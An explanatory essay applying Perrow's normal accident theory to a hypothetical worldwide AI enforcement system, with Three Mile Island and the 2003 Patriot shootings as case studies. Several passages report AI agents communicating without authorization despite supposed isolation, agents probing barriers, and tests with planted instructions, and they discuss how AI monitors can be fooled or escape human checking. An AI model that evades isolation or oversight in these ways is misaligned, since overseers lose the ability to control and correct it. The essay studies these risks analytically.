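# Normal accident theory and a worldwide AI enforcement system

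## A worldwide AI enforcement system and the question of accidents

A worldwide AI enforcement system is a hypothetical institution in which artificial intelligence would watch for catastrophic acts anywhere on Earth and stop them, with people mostly supervising. The acts might include releasing an engineered virus or secretly building a dangerous AI. Nobody has built such a system, but philosophers and AI researchers have discussed versions of it since the early 2000s. Much of that discussion is about who would control the system, whether it would keep the goals its makers gave it, and what life would be like under so much surveillance. Even if its goals were exactly right, the system could still fail by accident, and because it would operate everywhere, the accident might be very large.

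The case for a worldwide AI enforcement system often starts from what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". On this view, existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) is unusually high now because technology has given people the means to destroy themselves, but it will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), doubts this, but he works out what would have to be true for it to give a strong reason to reduce risk now. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two centuries and about a 1 percent chance of surviving twenty, so the dangerous period has to be short. The risk afterwards also has to be tiny. If the perils last two centuries, then in his model cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth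 16 centuries of human life when the later risk is 0.1 percent per century, but only 1.6 when it is 1 percent. Something therefore has to lower the risk and keep it low, and a global enforcer is one candidate. The researcher Carl Shulman, in a comment reproduced on the EA Forum's *Time of perils* page, imagines the same AI police systems enforcing bans on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

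Accidents matter so much to the case because the enforcer's own failures count toward the risk that remains once the perils are over. If it caused or failed to prevent a civilization-ending disaster once every hundred centuries on average, the later risk could not fall much below 1 percent per century, and at that level most of the benefit in Thorstad's model is gone.

### Three versions of the proposal

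The most abstract version is the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, published in a philosophy journal in 2006) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces on everyone else. All of these could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of separate powers may be unable to solve. The machine is the closest to an enforcement system. Bostrom imagines it as almost undetectable in daily life, a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions such as security.

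Bostrom's later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is much more concrete. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Restricting these materials would not work because they are everywhere, nor would deterrence, because some people would use the bomb even if it meant their own death. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, or more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion.

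The remaining option is what he calls preventive policing, the capacity to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. It would need strong global governance, since a single state that declined to police its citizens could allow the disaster to happen.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and general situation in real time. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a human officer at a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The wearer is arrested only if they continue after repeated warnings, and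 both AI and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year.

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not. He argues that the possibility adds a reason in favor of surveillance and global governance, but he does not recommend them, and he explicitly offers no judgment on the overall balance. He says little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, though he does warn in passing of a world order with a single point of failure.

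Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, is less neutral. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, concludes that trying to build an enforcer is probably a good idea, and a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), develops the proposal. The "Singularity" of the title is a runaway growth of machine intelligence beyond human control or understanding. The AI Nanny would be somewhat smarter than people, would have access to surveillance systems across the world, and would control a huge force of robots along with factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. Its makers would give it a fixed set of goals. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission, strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence, avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose,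 and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. (He admits the number is arbitrary.)

Here the AI makes the decisions, whereas in the Panopticon a human officer does, at least once the software has raised an alarm. Goertzel gives the AI so much responsibility because he expects people to become less able to keep track of dangerous technology themselves, while individuals and small groups become able to do more damage with less money and skill. He accepts that the arrangement would need something like a world government, or else one party strong enough to impose it on the rest. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) similarly concludes that a United Nations agency with the power to stop dangerous AI by force would amount to a world government with one specialized job.

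### What recent treaty proposals add

Governments have come closest to the idea when discussing biological weapons. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them, with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench, a website on disarmament, found the announcement lacking in substance. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, observed that no further action had followed by December. He reports that experts on the treaty disagree about how useful AI would be, but that none expects it to close the verification gap by itself. Verification is difficult because the same equipment and methods can make a medicine or a weapon, and an observer cannot immediately tell which is being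 made. A worldwide enforcer would face the same problem. Diplomacy has moved slowly since. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), verification was one of seven areas on which a working group still owed recommendations in September 2026, with five negotiating days left.

Most other recent proposals reverse the arrangement and put AI under inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run a separate verification effort, using satellite images, signals intelligence and the results of inspections. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend a plan in which the two governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) explains that the plan's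 central mechanism is that each side can see all of the other's AI research. If one side dislikes what it sees, the two discuss it and perhaps agree on a ban.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines a narrower case, an agreement to declare every AI training run above a certain size. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of their chip use. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access when the two didn't match. The parties would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

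These schemes keep detection well separate from the use of force. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves enforcement outside its scope. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers tools that detect violations, and recommends a follow-up investigation before anyone acts on the findings. Even detection is unfinished, since the mechanisms that Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* vary in maturity and still need research and testing. An enforcement system of the kind Goertzel imagines would itself detect violations, investigate them and act on them, and do so much faster.

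The treaty literature also hints at the accident problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that researchers have proposed many separate mechanisms but have little clarity about how to combine them so that they cover one another's weak points without creating new ones. Daley's central claim is similar. Better AI analysis of monitoring data would catch more cheating, but it would also expose more secrets unrelated to cheating, which gives states a reason to restrict the data. Both concerns are about parts that each do their job but work badly together.

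### A running example

To ask about accidents one needs a system with parts that can fail. The proposals above differ in their details, but a simple enforcement system would have at least these five:

1. Sensors, such as cameras, network monitors, and the logs of laboratories and data centers.
2. An AI that classifies what the sensors pick up as harmless or suspicious.
3. An AI that decides what to do about suspicious activity.
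4. Means of intervention, either physical (drones, robots, police) or digital (locking a machine, cutting off a network connection).
5. A channel that updates all the other parts, for instance with the description of a new threat.

Suppose a small laboratory orders several short pieces of DNA that would together form part of a dangerous virus. The supplier's log, which serves as a sensor, records the order. The classifying AI detects that the pieces fit together and flags the laboratory. The deciding AI checks the flag against other information, concludes that somebody is assembling the virus, locks the laboratory's equipment and sends a drone. The update channel then sends the new pattern to classifiers worldwide so they can catch the next attempt sooner.

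The first four parts have close counterparts in the High-tech Panopticon, except that an AI makes the decisions instead of a human officer. Bostrom does not describe an update channel in that vignette, but his worries about timing suggest that the system would be hard to run without one. He imagines a biology lab publishing a result and a blogger soon posting a way for anybody to turn it into a weapon. Classifiers everywhere might then have only hours or days to learn a method they had never seen.

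A worldwide AI enforcement system can fail in two ways. A lapse is a failure to stop a catastrophic act. For example, the classifier might wrongly judge that a DNA order is for vaccine research, allowing a virus to get out. Wrongful enforcement is action against people or infrastructure that posed no threat. For example, the system might shut down a laboratory that really was working on a vaccine, or every laboratory in the world that used the same equipment.

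A system that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer plots but target more innocent people, so guarding against one kind of failure tends to increase the other. The reasoning behind the proposals heavily favors avoiding lapses. If one malicious person could use a technology to kill billions, Bostrom says, prevention would have to be almost perfectly reliable. He also expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That would be wrongful enforcement that people had knowingly accepted, whereas nobody would have agreed beforehand to an accident that shut down hospitals or power grids across a continent.

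This discussion assumes that the system has the right goals. It tries to stop catastrophes, has no hidden aims, and has not been captured by a dictator or faction. This sets aside some of the most serious objections to the idea. Goertzel concedes that specifying an AI Nanny's goals precisely is hard and has no perfect solution, and Bostrom worries that a pernicious ideology might permanently capture a world government. The assumption favors the enforcer, but it separates the question of accidents from the question of goals. Right goals do not guarantee accurate sensors, correct beliefs or software that behaves as its makers expected. If a system with right goals would still be prone to disastrous accidents, then giving an AI the goals its makers intended, hard as that is, would not be enough to make a worldwide enforcer safe.

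### Two views of accidents in dangerous systems

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so trouble in one part quickly forces changes in others. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

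Research on high-reliability organizations began with the more hopeful observation that some organizations run hazardous technology for long periods with very few disasters. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied such organizations, including US Navy aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. They traced the good record largely to constant training, overlapping checks, and a habit of letting whoever knew most about a problem take charge of it, whatever their rank.

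## How unforeseen interactions arise

Perrow's theory begins with how the parts of a system affect one another. Most interactions in any system are what he calls linear, meaning that they follow an order somebody planned or at least one that people can see. If a machine breaks halfway down an assembly line, the machines after it run out of work, and everyone knows why. Complex interactions are those that nobody planned, or that a designer planned and everyone has since forgotten. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow treats interactive complexity as a property of the whole system rather than of any part or operator.

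One of his examples is an oil tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, grew thinner in the heat, leaked along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The tank and the engine had no connection except that they were close together. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire team opened a door and retreated from a series of explosions. The heat had burst three used gas cylinders that somebody had stored just inside the door, but the team thought the explosions came from more oil vapor.

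Perrow contrasts accidents like this, which he calls system accidents, with component failure accidents. If a dam bursts because its wall was weak, engineers understand how that led to the flood, even if they couldn't stop it. In a system accident, several failures, each perhaps trivial, interact in a way nobody anticipated. For some critical period the operators don't understand what is happening, because they either can't see the interaction or see it and don't believe it. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes component failure accidents as vastly more common. They are also easier to prevent, since a stronger wall or a better valve is often enough, while a system accident may involve no part that anyone would have thought worth replacing.

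### What happened at Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example is Three Mile Island, although Hopkins (2001) considers a rival explanation in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* The plant, in Pennsylvania, had two loops of water. The first carried heat from the reactor core, under high pressure that kept the water liquid. In the steam generators, this heat boiled water in the second loop, and the steam drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of steam, kept the pressure in the first loop steady.

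The accident went roughly as follows:

1. Just after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, probably because of a leak in the equipment that purified the water. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but the core continued to give off heat.
2. Emergency pumps started, but two valves in their pipes were closed, most likely since a test two days earlier. For eight minutes no water reached the steam generators.
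3. Pressure in the first loop rose and opened a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.
4. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. It actually showed only whether the control system had sent the valve a signal, not what the valve had done.
5. As the pressure fell, other pumps automatically began to inject emergency water. Steam forming around the core pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even though the loop was losing water. The operators concluded that the loop was too full and cut back the emergency water.
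6. The top of the core came out of the water and overheated. After 2 hours and 22 minutes somebody finally shut a backup valve and stopped the leak. Perrow credits the insight of a person who had just arrived.

More than half of the reactor core melted. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the plant released only a little radioactivity, which had no detectable health effects.

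Perrow counts four failures: in effect, the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three of them had happened before, and he thinks the operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. The closed valves probably did little damage by themselves, but they distracted the operators while the water was escaping.

The operators' mistake in step 5 looks foolish only in hindsight. They had no gauge for the water level over the core. The NRC explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for one. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, and their training had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill completely because this could damage the plant.

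Other clues had ordinary explanations too. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) describes how the operators dismissed a sudden spike in pressure as an instrument fault, when some instruments really were faulty. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, which should have suggested that the valve was open, but it had been leaking for weeks. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and at one point the computer printout was an hour and a half behind.

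Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back the emergency water when a relief valve stuck open. They did no harm, partly because the plant was running at only 9 percent of capacity. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo proposing to alert other plants, but the company didn't send it out until after the accident. Perrow does not put this down to simple negligence, because plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 incident reports a year, and it became clear which warning mattered only after the accident. The new instruction to keep the emergency water on proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and engineers changed it to something closer to the old one.

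### The number of combinations

The nuclear industry trained its operators for accidents with one main cause. Perrow thinks it unfortunately had a good reason, because the number of possible accidents with several causes is "nearly limitless".

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. With 100 parts, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. Testing all the triples at one a minute, day and night, would take 112 days. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves, in addition to its other parts. A thousand valves form 499,500 pairs, 166 million triples and 41 billion sets of four.

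These numbers overstate the danger, since most combinations are harmless. Perrow himself says that complex interactions are few even in complex systems. An engineer can also rule out many combinations at once by showing that two groups of parts cannot affect each other. But the numbers leave out the order and timing of failures, and they cover only listed parts. A list of the tanker's parts, for example, is unlikely to have included the used gas cylinders.

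### Marks of complexity in an enforcement system

Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* lists eight features that distinguish complex systems from linear ones. The table applies them to the five-part enforcement system described earlier (sensors, classifying AI, deciding AI, means of intervention and update channel). The examples are hypothetical, since no such system exists.

| Complex systems have | Linear systems have | Example in the enforcement system |
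|---|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts kept apart | The classifying and deciding AIs run in the same data centers, so a fire could stop both |
| Shared parts ("common-mode connections") | A dedicated connection for each purpose | One classifying AI handles DNA orders, network traffic and video |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems | Cutting a laboratory's network connection also silences the sensors there |
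| Few substitutes | Easy substitutes | No human staff could take over the classifying AI's workload |
| Unfamiliar feedback loops | Few feedback loops | An intervention changes what the sensors pick up next |
| Many controls that interact | Controls with a single purpose | A rule about biology and a rule about hacking both apply to one laboratory |
| Indirect readings | Direct readings | Sensors record purchases and movements, but not intentions |
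| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | Engineers cannot fully explain why the classifying AI flags one order and not another |

A designer could weaken some of these marks, for example by using separate classifiers for biology and for computer networks. Indirect readings would be much harder to avoid. At Three Mile Island, engineers could have installed a gauge to measure the water level over the core. No instrument measures whether a biologist means to cure a disease or spread one, so an enforcement system would have to infer intent from the biologist's behavior.

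### An accident in which every part works

Suppose the enforcement system has recently caught a group that split its DNA orders among many laboratories to avoid notice. The system then uses its update channel to set classifiers everywhere to look for orders that are harmless separately but form a dangerous virus together.

A month later a new disease breaks out. Forty hospital laboratories order DNA to develop tests for it, and each orders a different piece. The classifying AI correctly reports that the pieces together make up most of a dangerous virus and that all the orders came within two days. The deciding AI has a rule to cut suspected conspirators' network connections while it investigates, so that they cannot warn one another, and it disconnects all forty laboratories.

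The sensors then correctly report that forty laboratories under investigation have gone silent at the same moment. Another rule, written after an earlier case, treats sudden silence during an investigation as a sign of concealment. The deciding AI becomes more confident, locks the laboratories' equipment and sends drones to guard the doors. This leaves the hospitals unable to test patients during an epidemic.

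Every sensor reading was accurate, and both AIs followed rules that were each reasonable on their own. The system still punished someone wrongly, because it treated the effect of its own action as evidence of guilt. A designer could have fixed this loop in an afternoon, for example by labeling the silences that the system itself had caused, but only after thinking of it among all the other combinations of rules.

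Something similar happened among people in 1994, when two US fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. The fighter pilots had challenged the helicopters by radio and flown past to inspect them. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow summarizes a study by Scott Snook and attributes the shootdown to many small mistakes and mistaken beliefs, combined with poor coordination between organizations. He judges that the hundreds of corrective steps taken afterward were mostly irrelevant. Unlike the parts in the hypothetical case, the people here made errors, but no single error explains why the pilots fired.

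### Applications to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that many uses of AI might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. When a machine-learning system goes wrong, he wrote, it may be unclear whether the fault lies in a sensor, the training data, a deliberately misleading input or something else. People may also fail to recognize a near miss, and so learn nothing from it. Maas made an exception for uses such as advice on prison sentences, where human organizations act on the output slowly enough to notice errors. An enforcement system that had to stop an attack within hours would leave people much less time to notice them.

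Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, considered the AI of the time highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few systems connected one model to another. They expected this to change. They also proposed adding two properties to Perrow's scheme, availability and incompleteness. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain an AI model, so failures can start anywhere. Incompleteness means that AI models usually work only up to some level of accuracy, whereas a nuclear plant should work every time. In one of their examples, a small case of wrongful enforcement, translation software rendered "Good morning" as "Attack them", which led to an innocent man's arrest. This looks more like a component failure accident than a system accident, because the translation itself was faulty.

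Their remark that few systems connect AI models is now out of date. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, often work in groups and can become connected in ways nobody planned. Greenblatt (2026), who co-wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another without authorization. Capable agents may actively look for a way through barriers, unlike the oil on the tanker, which leaked into the next room.

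Lia and Dipta (2026) provide more controlled evidence in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They tested 16 models on everyday tasks such as changing a password, adding four hazards first separately and then together. The hazards were an unauthorized request to change the task, an instruction planted in a record, a message inviting the agent to alter an app it had no reason to touch, and a tool failure that left it unclear whether the tool had done its job. The average success rate fell from 69.5 percent with no hazards to 31.3 percent with all four. Up to 18.9 percent of the failures in the combined tests did not appear in any of the matching single-hazard tests. These failures may be examples of Perrow's unexpected interactions, and a tester who tried each hazard only separately would have missed them.

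In the same experiment, combining the four hazards produced new kinds of failure but did less total damage than the sum of their separate effects. Lia and Dipta measured a drop of 38.2 percentage points with all four hazards together, compared with 67.3 points when they added up the separate drops, apparently because different hazards often spoiled the same tasks. The tests involved single agents rather than a network, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence of failures among interacting agents in real use is still limited.

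*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing whole systems, because agents that each pass their own safety tests can still fail together, often only after many rounds of interaction. The test should resemble the real setting as closely as possible. That is feasible for a company's customer service agents, but the real setting for a worldwide enforcer includes every laboratory, government and computer network on Earth, and how people respond to being watched.

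### Could a more capable AI foresee the interactions?

Whether an interaction is unforeseen depends on who is trying to foresee it. PSNet (2019), a US government website on patient safety, explains Perrow's complexity as a situation in which no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, distinguishes his two kinds of accident by whether the designers anticipated the interaction. Both descriptions are about the limits of human foresight. An AI far more capable than people might foresee interactions that they cannot, in which case the system would not be complex in Perrow's sense, at least for the AI.

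This objection is strong. Perrow quotes an engineer who wrote, after an accident at his chemical plant, that a system needing "superhuman operators" ought to be modified. An advanced enforcement system might have such operators. A capable AI watching every instrument at Three Mile Island would probably have connected the low pressure with the hot pipe and realized that the valve was open. Given an accurate simulation of a plant with 100 parts, a computer could also quickly check all 161,700 combinations of three parts. Perrow accepts that better understanding helps, and says that air traffic control became less complex and less tightly coupled through better organization and technology.

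Tests of current models partly support the objection. In the experiment by Lia and Dipta, the five models that did best without hazards fell from 92.9 to 46.3 percent when all four hazards were present. The five weakest fell from 44 to about 20 percent, a smaller drop from a much lower start. GPT-6 Astra, only fifth without hazards, finished first with them, at 72.5 percent. So more capable models did better overall, but a model's performance without hazards was a poor guide to its performance with them. None of these models comes close to the system the objection describes.

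Even a far more capable enforcer would have to predict a system that includes itself. When it locks a laboratory or cuts a connection, it changes the evidence it will see next, as in the hypothetical epidemic. It must therefore predict its own later decisions, and perhaps those of copies elsewhere that have received different information. It cannot run a complete simulation of itself faster than real time, so it would have to use a simplified model, which might leave out the dangerous interaction. This argument is not a finding from accident research, and it doesn't prove that self-prediction must fail. Engineers can show that a thermostat will behave well without simulating every atom in it. A designer could make the enforcer easier to predict by restricting what it does, but it might then be less able to respond to new threats.

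The people and AI systems that the enforcer monitors would also adapt. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes complex adaptive systems as made up of agents that learn and change in response to one another. Unlike a valve, a plotter can study the enforcer and look for a combination of circumstances that it handles badly. Maas points out that attackers can fool neural networks with specially designed inputs, sometimes without inside knowledge of the network and in ways people can't see. Innocent people would adapt too. Laboratories might split or delay their orders to avoid false alarms, which would make their normal behavior look more like a plot.

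This would matter less if the enforcer were far more capable than everyone it watched, because it might then predict their adaptations too. An AI Nanny of the kind Goertzel proposes would try to keep that advantage by preventing the development of rivals. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes unpredictability as inherent in complex systems, which suggests that some surprises would remain, but this general claim doesn't establish how many there would be or how serious.

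People would also have trouble checking the enforcer's work, because if it foresees interactions that they cannot, they can't easily tell whether it has foreseen all of them. Maas gives the example of American Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. The human operators could have refused a mistaken request to fire, but they had come to trust the system and approved it out of habit. The more capable the enforcer, the more reasonable such trust would seem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which analyzes 695 incidents with AI agents, finds that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how an organization deploys an agent as well as on the model. Making the enforcer more intelligent would therefore not by itself give people those abilities.

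The difficulty of checking makes a claim of safety harder to confirm before people hand over control, though it doesn't make an accident more likely in the way that an adapting opponent does. People could still judge the system by its results, for instance by counting how many of the laboratories it locked turned out to be innocent. Such a count would reveal common mistakes but would be much less useful for finding rare combinations. In the operation over northern Iraq, only one of more than a thousand flights ended in a shootdown.

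## Why enforcement leaves little time to correct a mistake

In the hypothetical epidemic, the system would have done little harm if it had waited a day before disconnecting the forty laboratories. Somebody would have telephoned one of them, learned that it was developing a test, and called off the investigation. Whether people get the chance to correct a mistake like this depends on how tightly the parts of a system are coupled, which is the subject of the other half of Perrow's theory.

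### Tight and loose coupling

Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* lists the features of a tightly coupled system. The work cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method achieves the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Buffers and substitutes exist only if a designer built them in, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise with what is available.

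Perrow's example of a complex but loosely coupled system is a university. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class. Students can take many courses in a different order, and a dean can postpone or withdraw a bad decision. A dam, by contrast, is easy to understand but tightly coupled, because nobody can isolate a failed part to stop it from bringing down others.

An enforcement system would tend toward tight coupling because any delay gives a plotter more time. The order of the steps is also nearly fixed, since the system has to detect an act before deciding what to do about it, and decide before intervening. Some threats can be stopped in only one way. For example, neither deterrence nor control of materials would work against Bostrom's homemade atomic bomb, so somebody has to stop the plotter in person.

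The system would also have little slack. Governments would probably pay for enough reviewers and drones to meet ordinary demand, with some margin, but not for a hundred times as many. Substitutes would also be hard to find. A university can ask a retired professor to fill in, but few people outside the system would have the training and security clearance to review surveillance feeds at an hour's notice.

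Perrow says tight coupling in industry often exists to make production faster and more economical. A company could loosen the coupling in its plant and accept lower output, as he says Canada did with reactors that were reportedly safer but much less efficient than American ones. Loosening the coupling in an enforcement system might cause it to miss an attack, which is much harder to accept than lower output.

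Tight coupling also favors central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organization can see the whole system. Perrow thinks complexity calls for local control, because the people closest to a problem are the ones who can make sense of it. A local inspector might know that a hospital laboratory was busy testing patients, but a central AI that had to act quickly would close the laboratory before finding out what it was doing.

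### The time condition

Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, argues that protection must last longer than detection and reaction combined. In his example of a jewelry store robbery, the alarm and the police together take 121 seconds, so the store's window must hold for longer than that to stop the thieves, which an ordinary window would not do.

For an enforcement system it helps to split the reaction into a decision and an intervention. The system prevents an attack only if

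*detection time + decision time + intervention time < attack time*

Here the attack time runs from the first step the sensors could detect to the moment after which nobody can stop the harm. Subtracting the time needed for detection and intervention leaves the time available to find out whether the alarm is false. The table compares three threats, using invented figures.

| Threat | Attack time | Detection | Intervention | Left for the decision |
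|---|---|---|---|---|
| A virus assembled from ordered DNA | 60 days | 2 days | 1 day | 57 days |
| A bomb made from household materials | 3 hours | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| A software attack on a power grid | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 17 minutes |

With 57 days, an officer can call the laboratory, send an inspector and ask a second team to look at the evidence. If a human review takes 30 minutes, it also fits into the two hours available for the bomb, as long as a reviewer starts within an hour and a half. The attack on the grid leaves only 17 minutes, which is too short for that review, so the system must either act without a person or ask a person to approve something they have not had time to examine.

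Defenders of computer networks already work under similar time limits. Around 2018 the security company CrowdStrike promoted a "1-10-60" rule, under which a good organization detects an intrusion within one minute, works out what is happening within ten, and removes the intruder within an hour.

If AI detected attacks sooner and intervened faster, people could have more time to decide, but organizations may prefer to use the time saved to act sooner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US military used an AI-assisted targeting system in its war against Iran. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes, which helped the military attack thousands of targets in a short period.

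An attacker can also deliberately shorten the time enforcers have to respond. That time begins only when the sensors could detect something, so an attacker who prepares in ways that look innocent and leaves the one suspicious step until last gives enforcers little time, even if the preparation was slow.

### Scattered and simultaneous errors

Even when there is time for a review, somebody has to be free to do it. Suppose the system watches 8 billion people and raises one false alarm per million people a day. Reviewing those 8,000 alarms at 30 minutes each would take 4,000 hours, which 500 reviewers could cover in eight-hour shifts. That is a small staff for the whole world, even if it is doubled or tripled to cover weekends and holidays. Review also works well when the errors are unrelated. If the classifying AI is wrong about a chemist in Lyon and a farmer in Kenya for different reasons,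 two reviewers can correct the errors separately.

If a faulty update raised the rate to one false alarm per hundred people, the classifier would produce 80 million false alarms a day, and reviewing them would take 5 million people. The original 500 reviewers would need more than 27 years to get through a single day's alarms, and to keep up they would have to spend less than a fifth of a second on each.

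A jump this large would at least be obvious, and supervisors could suspend all interventions until engineers withdrew the update. That would prevent mass wrongful enforcement, but during the suspension nobody would stop any real plotters hidden among the 80 million suspects.

A smaller jump might be worse in one respect, because its cause would be less clear. If alarms rose tenfold to 80,000, the classifier might be faulty, or somebody might have published a recipe for a weapon that thousands of people were trying out. The supervisors would have enough reviewers to check only a tenth of the alarms, and they would have to decide what to do before the fastest of the possible attacks could be carried out.

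Human review can absorb scattered errors with separate causes, but it fails when many errors share a cause and arrive together. Hiring more reviewers helps only if the surge is no larger than the one planned for. This is what Perrow means when he says that the buffers in a tightly coupled system must be in place in advance.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Human review also fails if the reviewers just agree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. It can lead people to overlook a danger because no alarm sounded, or to act on a false alarm. The best-known military examples are the Patriot shootings that Maas cites. The Patriot is an air defense system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats.

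On the night of March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's computer classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet did not respond to an electronic query used to tell friends from enemies, most likely because of a power fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defense, within their rules, and killed both airmen.

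Several weaknesses combined. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had not practiced spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. A short delay might therefore have corrected the mistake even if nobody had understood it.

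About ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. More people reviewed the target this time, but operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 *Washington Post* article in the AI Incident Database. *Machine Failing*, a study of accidents with military software, gives a likely reason. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like the paths of ballistic missiles. Adding reviewers does little to prevent a mistake if they all rely on the same false data.

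These mistakes were rare given the number of chances to make one. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and nine enemy missiles that the Patriots engaged, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile. About 60 Patriot units were on the ground, so there may have been millions of occasions on which one observed a friendly aircraft, and even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen somewhere. A worldwide enforcer would have the same problem on a far larger scale. But the Patriots probably destroyed all nine missiles, and none did any damage. The board thought largely automatic operation would be necessary under heavy missile attack but suited the actual war poorly, and it recommended giving the operators more control.

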